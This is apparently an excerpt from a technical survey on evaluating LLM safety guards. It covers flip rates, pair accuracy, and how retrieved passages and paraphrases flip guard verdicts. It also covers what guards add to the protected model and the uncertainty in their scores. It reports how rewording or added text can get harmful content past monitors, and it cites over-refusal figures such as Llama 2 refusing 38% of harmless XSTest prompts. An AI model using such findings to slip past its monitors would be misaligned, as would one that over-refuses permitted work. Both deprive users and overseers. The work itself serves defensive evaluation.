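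Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. Making roughly 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work. They note that contrast sets can show that a model draws the line in the wrong place but can't confirm that the line is right, because nobody can label every input close to a given item.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to safety. To test whether chat models refuse harmless requests, they wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, in ten groups of 25, and minimally edited them to make harmful counterparts. For instance, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Six of the groups have one harmful prompt for each harmless one. In the four groups about discrimination and privacy, each harmful prompt is the counterpart of two harmless ones, so the set has 200 harmful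 prompts.

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts, including 24 of the 25 that place violent or criminal words in a safe context such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words. People who test guard models have since adopted the prompts, but the comparisons in earlier sections score each prompt separately, without comparing the verdicts within a pair.

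### Flip rate and the direction of a flip

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the guard gives two different verdicts. A tester can compute it without labels, so it works on large unlabelled collections. However, it counts harmful and helpful changes alike.

With labels, a tester can separate them. On a label-keeping pair, a flip away from the correct label means that the guard was right before the edit and wrong after it. A flip towards the correct label means the opposite. Since there are only two verdicts, every flip is one or the other, and

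change in accuracy = (flips towards − flips away) / number of pairs

Suppose an edit flips 110 of 1,000 verdicts. If 80 flip from correct to incorrect and 30 flip the other way, accuracy falls by 5 points. If 55 flip each way, accuracy doesn't change, so comparing accuracy before and after the edit would not reveal the instability.

### Pair accuracy

On label-reversing pairs, the guard's verdict should flip, so a low flip rate is a bad sign. The usual measure is pair accuracy, the share of pairs on which both verdicts are right. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in embodied AI, where a model judges whether an instruction is safe to carry out in a room shown in an image. The paper divides pairs into correct flips, flips in the wrong direction, and pairs with no flip.

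A program that flags everything has a pair accuracy of zero. Its F1 on the same pairs would be 66.7%.

Recall and specificity (the share of harmless items that a guard lets through) do not determine pair accuracy. Every pair has one of four outcomes. Let *a* be the share of pairs with both verdicts right, *b* the share with both members flagged, *c* the share with both let through, and *d* the share with both wrong. Recall is then *r* = *a* + *b* and specificity is *s* = *a* + *c*. Because the four shares add up to 1,

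pair accuracy = *a* = *r* + *s* − 1 + *d*

Since *d* can't be negative, pair accuracy is at least *r* + *s* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). It also can't exceed *r* or *s*, so the smaller of the two is the upper limit. For a guard with 90% recall and 90% specificity, the limits are 80% and 90%. These two invented guards sit at the two ends:

| Outcome, per 100 pairs | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
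| Both right | 80 | 90 |
| Both flagged | 10 | 0 |
| Both let through | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 |

If errors on the two members were independent, pair accuracy would be 81%, close to Guard A's.

Guard B's higher pair accuracy does not by itself make it the better model, because the two guards make the same number of mistakes and Guard B gets both verdicts wrong on ten pairs. The formula implies that whenever two guards have the same recall and specificity, the one with the higher pair accuracy must also have more pairs with both verdicts wrong. The two would do equally well on such items in an application that judges each message separately. Pair accuracy is most useful for finding guards that ignore the edit, and a report should give all four outcomes.

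The limits can be fairly tight. On GuardianBench, Claude Opus 4.5 has a recall of 31.9% and a specificity of 94.4%, so its pair accuracy had to fall between 26.3% and 31.9%, and it measured 28.7%. The model flipped in the wrong direction on 2.4% of pairs and gave both members the same verdict on the other 68.9%.

The formula requires each item to belong to only one pair. In some XSTest groups, two harmless prompts share a harmful counterpart. A tester can treat those three prompts as one set and require all three verdicts to be right, as in contrast consistency.

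### Shifts in score

A verdict changes only when the unsafe score crosses the threshold. For guards that give a score, a tester can also measure

mean shift = average of (unsafe score after the edit − unsafe score before it)

Suppose an edit lowers the unsafe score of every harmful item from 0.95 to 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, the flip rate is zero, but the mean shift is −0.35. At a threshold of 0.7, every verdict flips. A developer can therefore use the mean shift to see that verdicts might flip at thresholds the test did not use. Positive and negative shifts can cancel out, so a report should include the mean absolute shift as well as the signed mean.

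Here, *d* is again the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. The same shift in *d* changes the score less when the score is near 0 or 1. An edit that lowers *d* from 6 to 4 only reduces the score from 0.998 to 0.982, but one that lowers *d* from 1 to −1 reduces it from 0.73 to 0.27 and flips the verdict. Averaging the shift in *d* counts both edits equally.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that changing gender can shift a model's scores while hardly affecting its answers. They gave Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gendered words changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the difference between the two answers' logits) by about 0.5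 on average. This rarely changed the answer because the log-odds varied widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. In a guard model, a shift of this size would matter mainly for items close to the threshold.

### Adding retrieved documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. If the guard receives this expanded prompt, harmless documents should not affect its verdict on the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks. It compared each guard's verdict on the request alone with its verdict after adding the five Wikipedia passages that a keyword search ranked highest. The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, plus gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two general-purpose models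 prompted to act as guards.

The passages flipped 10.9% of prompt verdicts on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across guards. On average, 72% of a guard's flips were away from the correct label. Every request was harmful, so each of those flips is a new miss. Llama Guard 4 did worst, flipping on 24% of the requests. About 90% of those flips were in the wrong direction, which implies that its miss rate rose by a net 19 points or so.

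She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 harmless requests from XSTest and OR-Bench. About 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were from the correct label to the wrong one. The passages pushed verdicts towards "safe" on both harmful and harmless requests, which increased misses and reduced false alarms. This looks more like a higher threshold for flagging than random instability. A developer whose guard gives a score could test whether lowering the threshold for prompts with documents recovers some of the lost recall.

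For response classification, the study used 54,179 answers from eight models, and adding the passages to the prompt flipped 8.4% of verdicts on average. The answers had no labels, so She and colleagues labelled 150 of the flips by hand, 30 for each guard, and judged that 64% moved away from the correct label. The share was 80% for Llama Guard 4 but only 33% for Llama Guard 3, whose flips were mostly corrections. With only 30 flips per guard, each guard's figure has a margin of error of about 15 points.

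Stability on one task did not carry over to the other. gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on prompts but the least stable on responses. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on prompts but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses.

Most of the flips occurred with just one passage, and adding more caused few others. However, the share of Llama Guard 4's prompt flips that were away from the correct label rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Telling the guards to ignore the documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five on prompts and for all five on responses. On prompts, it also raised the share of flips away from the correct label for four of the five guards. Having gpt-oss-120B reason longer lowered its flip rate by only 0.5 points on prompts and 1.5 on responses.

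### Rewording the answer

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) looked at a smaller edit, rewording the answer that the guard judges. In one example, a guard gives a polite refusal an unsafe score of 0.02 and a differently worded refusal 0.59. For the main test, Qwen1.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, paraphrased each answer several times, and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning.

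The study counts an answer as flipped if any of its paraphrases gets a different verdict from the original. This produces much higher figures than counting each pair separately. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, an answer with ten paraphrases would have a 40% chance of at least one flip. The percentages below are therefore not comparable with those for retrieved documents.

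The first three numeric columns group the answers by the guard's unsafe score for the original wording. The last column comes from a later test on unusual styles and covers only answers that scored 0.25 or below in their original wording.

| Guard | 0.75 or above | In between | 0.25 or below | Unusual styles, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 6.5%, then 10.0% |
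| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 13.3%, then 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 18.9%, then 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 49.4%, then 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 9.7%, then 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 11.5%, then 10.2% |

With ordinary paraphrases, the verdict flipped even once for fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard confidently passed, so the refusal example is not typical. Answers that a guard confidently flagged were far less stable, which is more worrying because it suggests that rewording can get harmful text past a guard. But this group may have contained few answers, judging by round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. Some of the flips may also be corrections, since a false alarm caused by odd wording will often disappear when the words change.

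Pinneri and Louizos propose a remedy that needs no labels. For each set of paraphrases, they compute one target score, then fine-tune the guard to bring its score for every paraphrase closer to that target. The obvious target, the average score, gave some of the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on BeaverTails fell slightly. For some guards, no answers remained in the confidently unsafe group.

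Their own target is a percentile of the safety scores (one minus the unsafe score), chosen according to how those scores are spread. If the guard scores a few paraphrases as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which keeps it among the scores of the less safe majority. If the guard scores a few as much less safe than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. If the spread is roughly symmetrical, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

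Training on this target lowered the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards, and by about 1.6 points on average across all six. But the average flip rate gives the table's three score groups equal weight, so a few confidently flagged answers can count as much as many confidently passed ones.

The results were more mixed when the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama or pirates, none of which appeared in the training data. After training, three of the six guards flipped more often on answers they had confidently passed, as the last column shows. The method seems to make guards more consistent on rewordings like those in the training data, but its benefits for other rewordings are less certain.

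Flip rates within score groups can also mislead. After temperature scaling, ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle group dropped from 50% to 3%, even though no verdicts changed. The scaling had only moved answers between groups.

### Paired training data

*HaloGuard 1.0* trains a guard on pairs of similar prompts with opposite labels. For every narrow kind of harm in its policy, a language model writes harmful prompts and harmless twins that share the topic and much of the vocabulary but have a legitimate purpose. For example, a prompt about arson and one about fire investigation can both use the word "accelerant". The paper lists nine kinds of legitimate purpose, including legal, historical, journalistic and forensic. The source data contains 155,769 harmless twins.

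The same alarming words appear under both labels so that a guard model can't rely on vocabulary as a shortcut. If the developers wrap a harmful prompt in a role-play or a block of code, they do the same to harmless prompts, so the wrapper carries no information about the label.

For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. A label-keeping test that gives the guard the same harmless sentence in two languages is enough to find such a fault.

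Pairs also affect how developers should divide their data. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps a prompt, its twin and all their variants and translations in the same split. If the harmful prompt were in the training data and its twin in the test set, the guard would be tested on a topic it had already seen with the opposite label, and the score would no longer measure performance on new material.

HaloGuard's twins are less closely matched than XSTest's minimally edited prompts. The developers wanted plausible requests, so a twin can differ from its partner in framing and detail as well as purpose. The instructions for each harmless twin list four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or similar references. If many of these end up in the prompts, a guard could learn to treat official names as a sign of safety. The benchmark results are F1 scores and error rates on individual prompts. These reflect every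 aspect of the training data, so they are weak evidence for the effect of pairing. Pair accuracy on held-out twins would test that effect more directly.

### Comparing with neutral edits

A flipped verdict shows that the guard responded to the edit, but every edit changes several things. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the gender of the person in the text and the tokens the model reads. If almost any small change would have flipped the verdict, the flip is not evidence of sensitivity to gender.

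Yang and colleagues demonstrate the problem on medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, on 14.9% of 919 questions. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. They therefore recommend making a neutral edit to each item as well and testing the difference:

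excess flip rate = flip rate for the edit of interest − flip rate for the neutral edit

The neutral edit has to be about as large as the edit of interest. Otherwise, a large edit would look important beside a small paraphrase even if its content had no effect. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes nearly the same share of tokens as the edit of interest, and they also try adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence.

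They applied the matched paraphrase to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. The reanalysis ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five metrics and two models. Only five results remained significant after correction for multiple testing, all from adding expressive language, such as exclamations and words like "really", to the smaller model's prompts. No effect of gender remained significant. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than the model's random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with the paraphrase, so running the same prompt several times is not a sufficient control.

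A method that rejects so much might be too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far above the baseline, so the test can find a strong effect. It also still found the gender effect in the biographies. But the medical reanalysis had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could easily have missed modest effects. Flip rate was also among the weaker metrics. In simulations, metrics that compare the answer probabilities for each item were much better at detecting small effects.

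These experiments used general-purpose models, but the same reasoning applies to guards. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added refusal language to harmful responses. Of the five guards in their main comparison, the two with the lowest F1 also had the lowest flip rates, close to the rates for neutral insertions. The pattern does not hold across all nine guards they tested, so a low F1 does not indicate stability either.

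In the retrieved-documents study, She and colleagues also tried random Wikipedia passages, which are close to a neutral edit. On prompts, random passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from adding any text at all, while relevance seems to matter less and its effect varies by guard.

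This matters for explaining the flips but much less for deciding whether to use the guard. An operator whose chatbot adds documents to every prompt will get all the flips, whatever causes them, so the raw flip rate is the relevant number for that decision. The excess over the flip rate from a neutral edit is evidence about the cause. A confidence interval for that excess has to come from resampling whole pairs, so that all versions of an item stay together.

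### Edits written by a model

All of these measures assume that each edit had its intended effect on the label. Edits that fail to do this can make a better guard look worse. If a share *e* of the edits meant to keep the label change it, a perfect guard has a flip rate of *e*, while a program that always answers "safe" has a flip rate of zero. If a share *e* of the edits meant to reverse the label fail to do so, a perfect guard's pair accuracy is 1 − *e*.

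Language models now write many of these edits, and some are doubtful. For example, one paraphrase in *Guarding the Meaning* changes "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard's unsafe score fell from 0.79 to 0.10, but at least part of that fall may be reasonable, because the paraphrase excludes only people without permission rather than everybody.

Pinneri and Louizos used a model to filter their paraphrases and tested it on a public set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They report a precision of over 90% in the main text, but it was 64% at the similarity level they adopted, so more than a third of the pairs the model accepted did not have the same meaning by that standard. Precision passed 90% only when they used a looser definition of similarity or accepted only verdicts with a probability of at least 98%, which kept 6.5% of the true matches.

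The 64% precision probably overstates the problem, because precision depends on prevalence here too, and only about a quarter of the sentence pairs in that check were true matches. If 80% of the candidate paraphrases kept the meaning, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%. But a paraphrase that subtly changes the meaning is harder to reject than a sentence about something else, so the true precision could be well below 96%.

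Bad paraphrases in a neutral baseline bias the conclusion in the opposite direction by raising the baseline flip rate, so a real effect of the edit being tested must be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for clinical texts, where a small rewording can change the emphasis or make a patient seem less reliable. This is another reason their null results don't prove that gender has no effect.

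Edits that reverse an item's label are harder to automate than edits that preserve it. Gardner and colleagues argue that a program that can reliably change the label usually must already be able to classify the item. Automated edits may therefore have the same blind spots as the guards they are used to test. In the HaloGuard pipeline, harmless twins can end up containing usable instructions, and translations of harmful prompts can soften the request, so the developers check for both and reject or rewrite the failures.

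A model that checks the edits can also fail. In a trial with 30 Amharic translations of harmful prompts, HaloGuard's checker rejected 29, although manual review found them accurate. The developers turned off that check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Gardner and colleagues suggest automating the easier edits, such as paraphrases, and having people write the edits that reverse a label. When that is too slow, people can at least check a random sample of the pairs a model writes. They should label each member separately, without seeing its partner or the intended label. The sample should include pairs on which the guard's verdict stayed the same, because when an edit fails to reverse the label as intended, an unchanged verdict looks like a mistake even if it is correct.

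## What a guard adds to the model it protects

A tester can remove the guard and rerun the same input to see what the protected model would have done on its own. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a guard often blocks a request that the model would have refused anyway.

A harmful request can have four outcomes:

| | Model would refuse | Model would answer |
|---|---|---|
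| Guard flags | no harmful answer either way | harmful answer prevented |
| Guard passes | the model refuses | harmful answer reaches the user |

A catch in the left column prevents nothing and a miss there does no harm, but recall counts both in full. Suppose a model alone would refuse 80 of 100 harmful requests and answer the other 20. These are two invented guards in front of it:

| | Guard A | Guard B |
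|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 80 the model would refuse | 76 | 50 |
| Flagged, of the 20 the model would answer | 4 | 15 |
| Overall recall | 80% | 65% |
| Guard's share of all refusals | 95% | 68% |
| Recall on requests the model would answer | 20% | 75% |
| Harmful answers left, from 20 | 16 | 5 |

Guard A has the higher overall recall, but it prevents four harmful answers and Guard B prevents 15.

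The last three rows measure different things. The guard's share of refusals is its blocks divided by its blocks plus the model's own refusals, which for Guard A is 80 / (80 + 4). Recall on answered requests uses only the right column of the first table. The change in harmful answers compares the guarded system with a run without a guard. If the model would answer a share *q* of the harmful requests, and the guard's recall is *c* on those and *u* on the rest, then

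overall recall = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*u*

reduction in harmful answers = *qc*

With *q* at 20%, the requests that the model would refuse have four times the weight of the others in overall recall. For one model and one set of requests, *q* is the same for every guard, so ranking guards by *c* or by the reduction gives the same order. Across models, the same *c* can give very different reductions. A guard with *c* at 75% lowers the rate of harmful answers by 60 percentage points if *q* is 80%, but by 1.5 points if *q* is 2%.

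### The guard's share of refusals

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that measuring the guard's share of refusals takes very little work. When the guard blocks an answer, it substitutes a fixed refusal message, so a tester can count the guard's refusals by searching for that exact message. A judge model then counts refusals among the remaining responses, so the two counts can't overlap. The tester needs only stored responses for both counts.

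They put WildGuard in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. The guard's share depended on what it was able to read:

- It was 0% when the guard's input didn't contain the request.
- It was 41% to 45% when the guard read the same text as the model. The guard blocked 28 to 30 requests, and the model refused another 34 to 44.
- It was 99% when the evaluation gave the guard a plain version of the request, which no deployed guard would have. The guard blocked 98, and the model refused about one.

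The rate of harmful answers was 24 to 47 points lower in the third setting than in the second. Readers who saw only those rates would probably conclude that the guard had become better at detecting harm, so a report needs to state exactly what text the guard received.

The share is useful for checking who deserves the credit. In one test, a guarded system refused 91 of 100 requests although its guard had blocked none. But the share doesn't measure harm prevented, as Zhang and colleagues themselves point out. Their results for plainly written requests illustrate this:

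| Guard | Protected model | Blocked, of 100 | Share of refusals | Harmful answers without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Pixtral | 81 | 89% | 45 | 9 |
| WildGuard | InternVL3 | 100 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| WildGuard | Pixtral | 100 | 100% | 45 | 0 |

Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests when placed in front of each model, Pixtral and InternVL3, and produced most of the refusals in both cases. It prevented 36 harmful answers from Pixtral but did not reduce the overall number from InternVL3.

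### Recall on the requests the model would answer

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the right column directly. The test has 647 harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, each written in three wordings with the same intent. The protected model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, responded eight times to each wording, and a request counted as answered in that wording if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the 647 requests in one wording, 71 in another and 12 in the third.

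Karne tested four text guards and three monitors that read the protected model's internal activations. Each had a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. On the wording that the model answered most often, all seven caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The four text guards cover that whole range:

| Guard | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio (95% interval) |
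|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26% | 4% | 6.4 (4.0–12.9) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 26% | 2.1 (1.7–2.6) |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 (1.2–1.6) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 63% | 55% | 1.1 (1.0–1.3) |

Raising the false-alarm limit to 10% left Llama Guard 3's ratio at 3.1, while the other three guards had ratios of 1.1 or 1.2.

Karne's checks make it unlikely that the whole explanation is that the model answered the milder requests, which guards also have less reason to flag. Pooled over the four guards, the ratio was above 1 in all eight harm categories. For 86% of the 344 requests that the model refused in the third wording but answered in another, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

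Karne also concludes that the monitors rank differently by recall on answered requests than by overall recall, but the evidence for this is weaker. On the wording in the table, the four guards have the same order by both measures. On the second wording, Llama Guard 3 is ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard overall (77% to 74%) and behind it on answered requests (35% to 39%), but with only 71 answered requests, the latter gap is about three requests. The wording changes the order more, since gpt-oss-safeguard has the lowest overall recall of the four on the wording the model almost always refuses and the highest on the one it most often answers. A test set of requests that models readily refuse can therefore favour the wrong guard even when guards are compared only by overall recall.

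If a tester counts a request as answered when at least one of eight responses complies, a request the model answers once counts the same as one it always answers. To estimate how much harm a guard prevents, the tester can instead weight each request by the share of its responses that are harmful.

### Running the same requests with and without the guard

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a simple way to make the comparison. The researchers stored one unguarded answer per prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and the scores from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. They could then calculate the result at any threshold without running either model again.

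Without a guard, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts and refused 3 of 250 harmless ones. With Jev blocking prompts at a threshold of 0.5, the model answered 17 harmful prompts, and the system refused 27 harmless ones. The published counts imply that Jev caught 96.8% of the harmful prompts the model would have answered and 97.4% of those it would have refused. So Karne's gap doesn't appear in every test. This model refuses so few harmful prompts that overall recall is nearly the same as recall on answered prompts.

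A model can answer a prompt without producing harmful content. One of the researchers read 40 of the 527 responses and found that six were safe. A model may also decline and then partly comply. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, separate judges marked 5.2% of responses as both refusals and harmful. A tester should therefore count harmful answers directly instead of subtracting refusals from the total.

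Reusing stored answers also removes a source of noise. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same 100 requests to unguarded commercial models twice, the rate of harmful answers moved by up to 7 points, and as many as 28 verdicts changed. If the model generated new answers for each guard, changes of that size could be mistaken for the guard's effect.

*WildGuard* reports an early comparison of guards placed in front of two versions of Tulu-2 7B, one with extra safety training and one without. The test used 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, and GPT-4 judged whether the system complied or refused.

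| Guard | Harmful answered, no extra training | Harmful answered, extra training | Harmless refused, no extra training | Harmless refused, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

MD-Judge prevents twice as many answers as Llama Guard 2 when placed in front of the first version. In front of the second, each guard prevents about eight answers in 2,000, but MD-Judge refuses six times as many harmless prompts as Llama Guard 2. A developer could reasonably pick MD-Judge for the first version and Llama Guard 2 for the second.

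Some reports give only the relative change. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a figure of −50% means that Llama Guard 3 halved the model's violations. A guard that cuts harmful answers from 80% to 40% and one that cuts them from 2% to 1% would both score −50%, so readers also need the rate without a guard.

Adding one safeguard at a time separates the guard's effect from that of the model's training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's guards, does this with prompts from people who were trying to break the system. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input guard lowered the rate to 2%, and then adding an output guard lowered it to 0.5%. Because the output guard was added after the input guard, it might have lowered the rate by much more than 1.5 points on its own.

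The harm a guard does also depends on the model it protects, because a false alarm only matters if the model would have answered the harmless request. Operators can measure this on their own traffic with a shadow deployment, in which the guard records verdicts but doesn't act on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate was probably lower.

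### A score tied to one model

These scores describe a guard and a model together, so they can change when the developer changes the model. The Tulu-2 and Pixtral results show how large the effect can be. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the protected model, the model answered 482 requests in the first wording instead of 340, and the text guards' ratios fell to between 1.0 and 3.4. However, the four guards kept the same order, so the ranking may stay valid for longer than the scores.

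The objection is strong for a public leaderboard, which would need a separate table for each protected model. It matters much less to a deployer, who has one model to protect and needs to know what a guard adds to it. Repeating the measurement after a model update also takes little work. An input guard's verdicts don't depend on the protected model, so the deployer only has to collect and judge new answers, a few thousand by Karne's estimate. An output guard also has to classify the new answers. Leaderboards could help by publishing each guard's verdict on every item, which deployers could combine with their own model's answers.

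The harder problem is that a safe model answers few harmful prompts, which leaves few items to score. The safety-trained Tulu-2 answered about 46 of 2,000 harmful prompts, and Gemma answered 12 of 647 requests in the third wording. Overall recall therefore still has some value. It also matters because later fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals, and the guard would then need to catch prompts that the model now refuses on its own.

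### Choosing a second guard

A second guard helps only if it catches harmful requests that the first guard passes and the model would answer. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer with each guard alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both on the same inputs as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

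where ρ is the correlation between the two guards' failures. If each guard alone leaves 20% harmful answers, the pair leaves 4% when ρ is 0 and 12% when ρ is 0.5.

The protected model can create such a correlation by itself. Suppose it answers 20% of harmful requests, and two guards each miss half of those independently. With either guard alone, 10% of harmful requests are still answered, and with both, 5% are, so ρ is 0.44 even though the guards' errors are unrelated. A tester who measures ρ therefore also needs a run with no guard.

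Alotaibi and Ahmed included a control with no safeguard when they tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One safeguard was an 8B guard model, and the others included text filters and classifiers that read the model's activations. They tested each safeguard separately and compared failures between pairs. In the 15 pairs without the guard model, failures correlated at 0.49 to 0.65, but failures in two runs with no safeguard also correlated at 0.62. The data therefore can't show that any two safeguards share a weakness specific to them. Much of the correlation came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others.

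On a second model, Llama-2-7B, one activation classifier blocked 514 of 800 harmful prompts (64%), but the results were almost the same as with no safeguard because nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. The block rate alone would therefore overstate how much protection the classifier adds.

Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled and tested four pairs on Vicuna, and none did better than its stronger member alone. None of these pairs included the guard model, so they are weak evidence about combining two guards. Karne provides more direct evidence by testing all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. When each monitor was limited to 1% false alarms, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests that the model refused in the third wording but answered in another, while the best single monitor missed 153. But the pair raised more false alarms, 1.8% in total. When the pair as a whole was limited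 to 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor by blocking every request that either of its monitors flagged, and only one pair beat it by averaging the two monitors' rankings.

Measuring safeguards separately can also underestimate how often they cause refusals of harmless prompts when combined. In separate tests of seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of the prompts, but the combined system refused 83. Some of these safeguards change how the model generates its answer, which can cause new refusals. Combining two input guards that only block prompts shouldn't have this effect.

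All of these comparisons are limited because attackers can change their requests in response to the guard, and a fixed list of requests can't measure that change. The 8B guard model reduced one automated attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but reduced another's only from 22% to 19%.

To choose a second guard against ordinary misuse, a developer can collect the requests that pass the first guard and get a harmful answer, then find which candidate catches the most of them within a shared false-alarm limit. The comparison should also include changing the first guard's threshold. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari had Jev also check the answers to prompts with middling scores, the number of harmful prompts answered fell from 47 to 40, but the number of harmless prompts refused rose from 4 to 10. Checking only the prompts, with a threshold higher than the original 0.5, also refused 10 harmless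 prompts but left only about 33 harmful ones answered. They chose that threshold on the same prompts, so its advantage may be smaller on new ones.

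## Uncertainty in a score and in a difference between two guards

Every score in the earlier sections comes from a limited set of items, and another set of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The score is then an estimate of how the guard would do on the whole population. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value.

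Accuracy, recall and the false-alarm rate are simple proportions, so their standard error has a short formula. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* items,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of *p*. If many testers each drew a new set of items and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the method's coverage.

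For recall, *n* is the number of harmful items, and for the false-alarm rate it is the number of harmless ones. The example guard from the first section, tested on 200 harmful and 800 harmless items, has a recall of 80%, give or take 5.5 points, and a false-alarm rate of 10%, give or take 2.1 points. A large test set can therefore still measure recall imprecisely if few of its items are harmful.

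### The item bootstrap

F1, AUROC and ECE are not simple proportions, and the formula above doesn't apply to them. The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated recalculation:

1. Run the guard once and store each item's label, verdict and unsafe score.
2. Draw *n* items at random from the *n* items in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
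3. Calculate the score on the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, often 10,000.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Step 3 works for any metric calculated from the stored results, including a weighted average over several datasets. The guard doesn't have to run again, so 10,000 draws usually take very little computing time.

If the tester decided in advance how many harmful and how many harmless items to include, step 2 should draw those same numbers of each. Otherwise the prevalence changes from draw to draw, and F1 changes with it.

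F1 does have an approximate formula, which is useful for checking a bootstrap program. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, derive it as

standard error of F1 = √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

The example guard's F1 of 72.7% has a standard error of 2.4 points, so its interval is 68.0% to 77.4%.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Young's test of ten guards supports this. With 10,000 draws, the bootstrap interval for Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 83.4% to 87.1%, while the short formula gives 83.5% to 87.1%.

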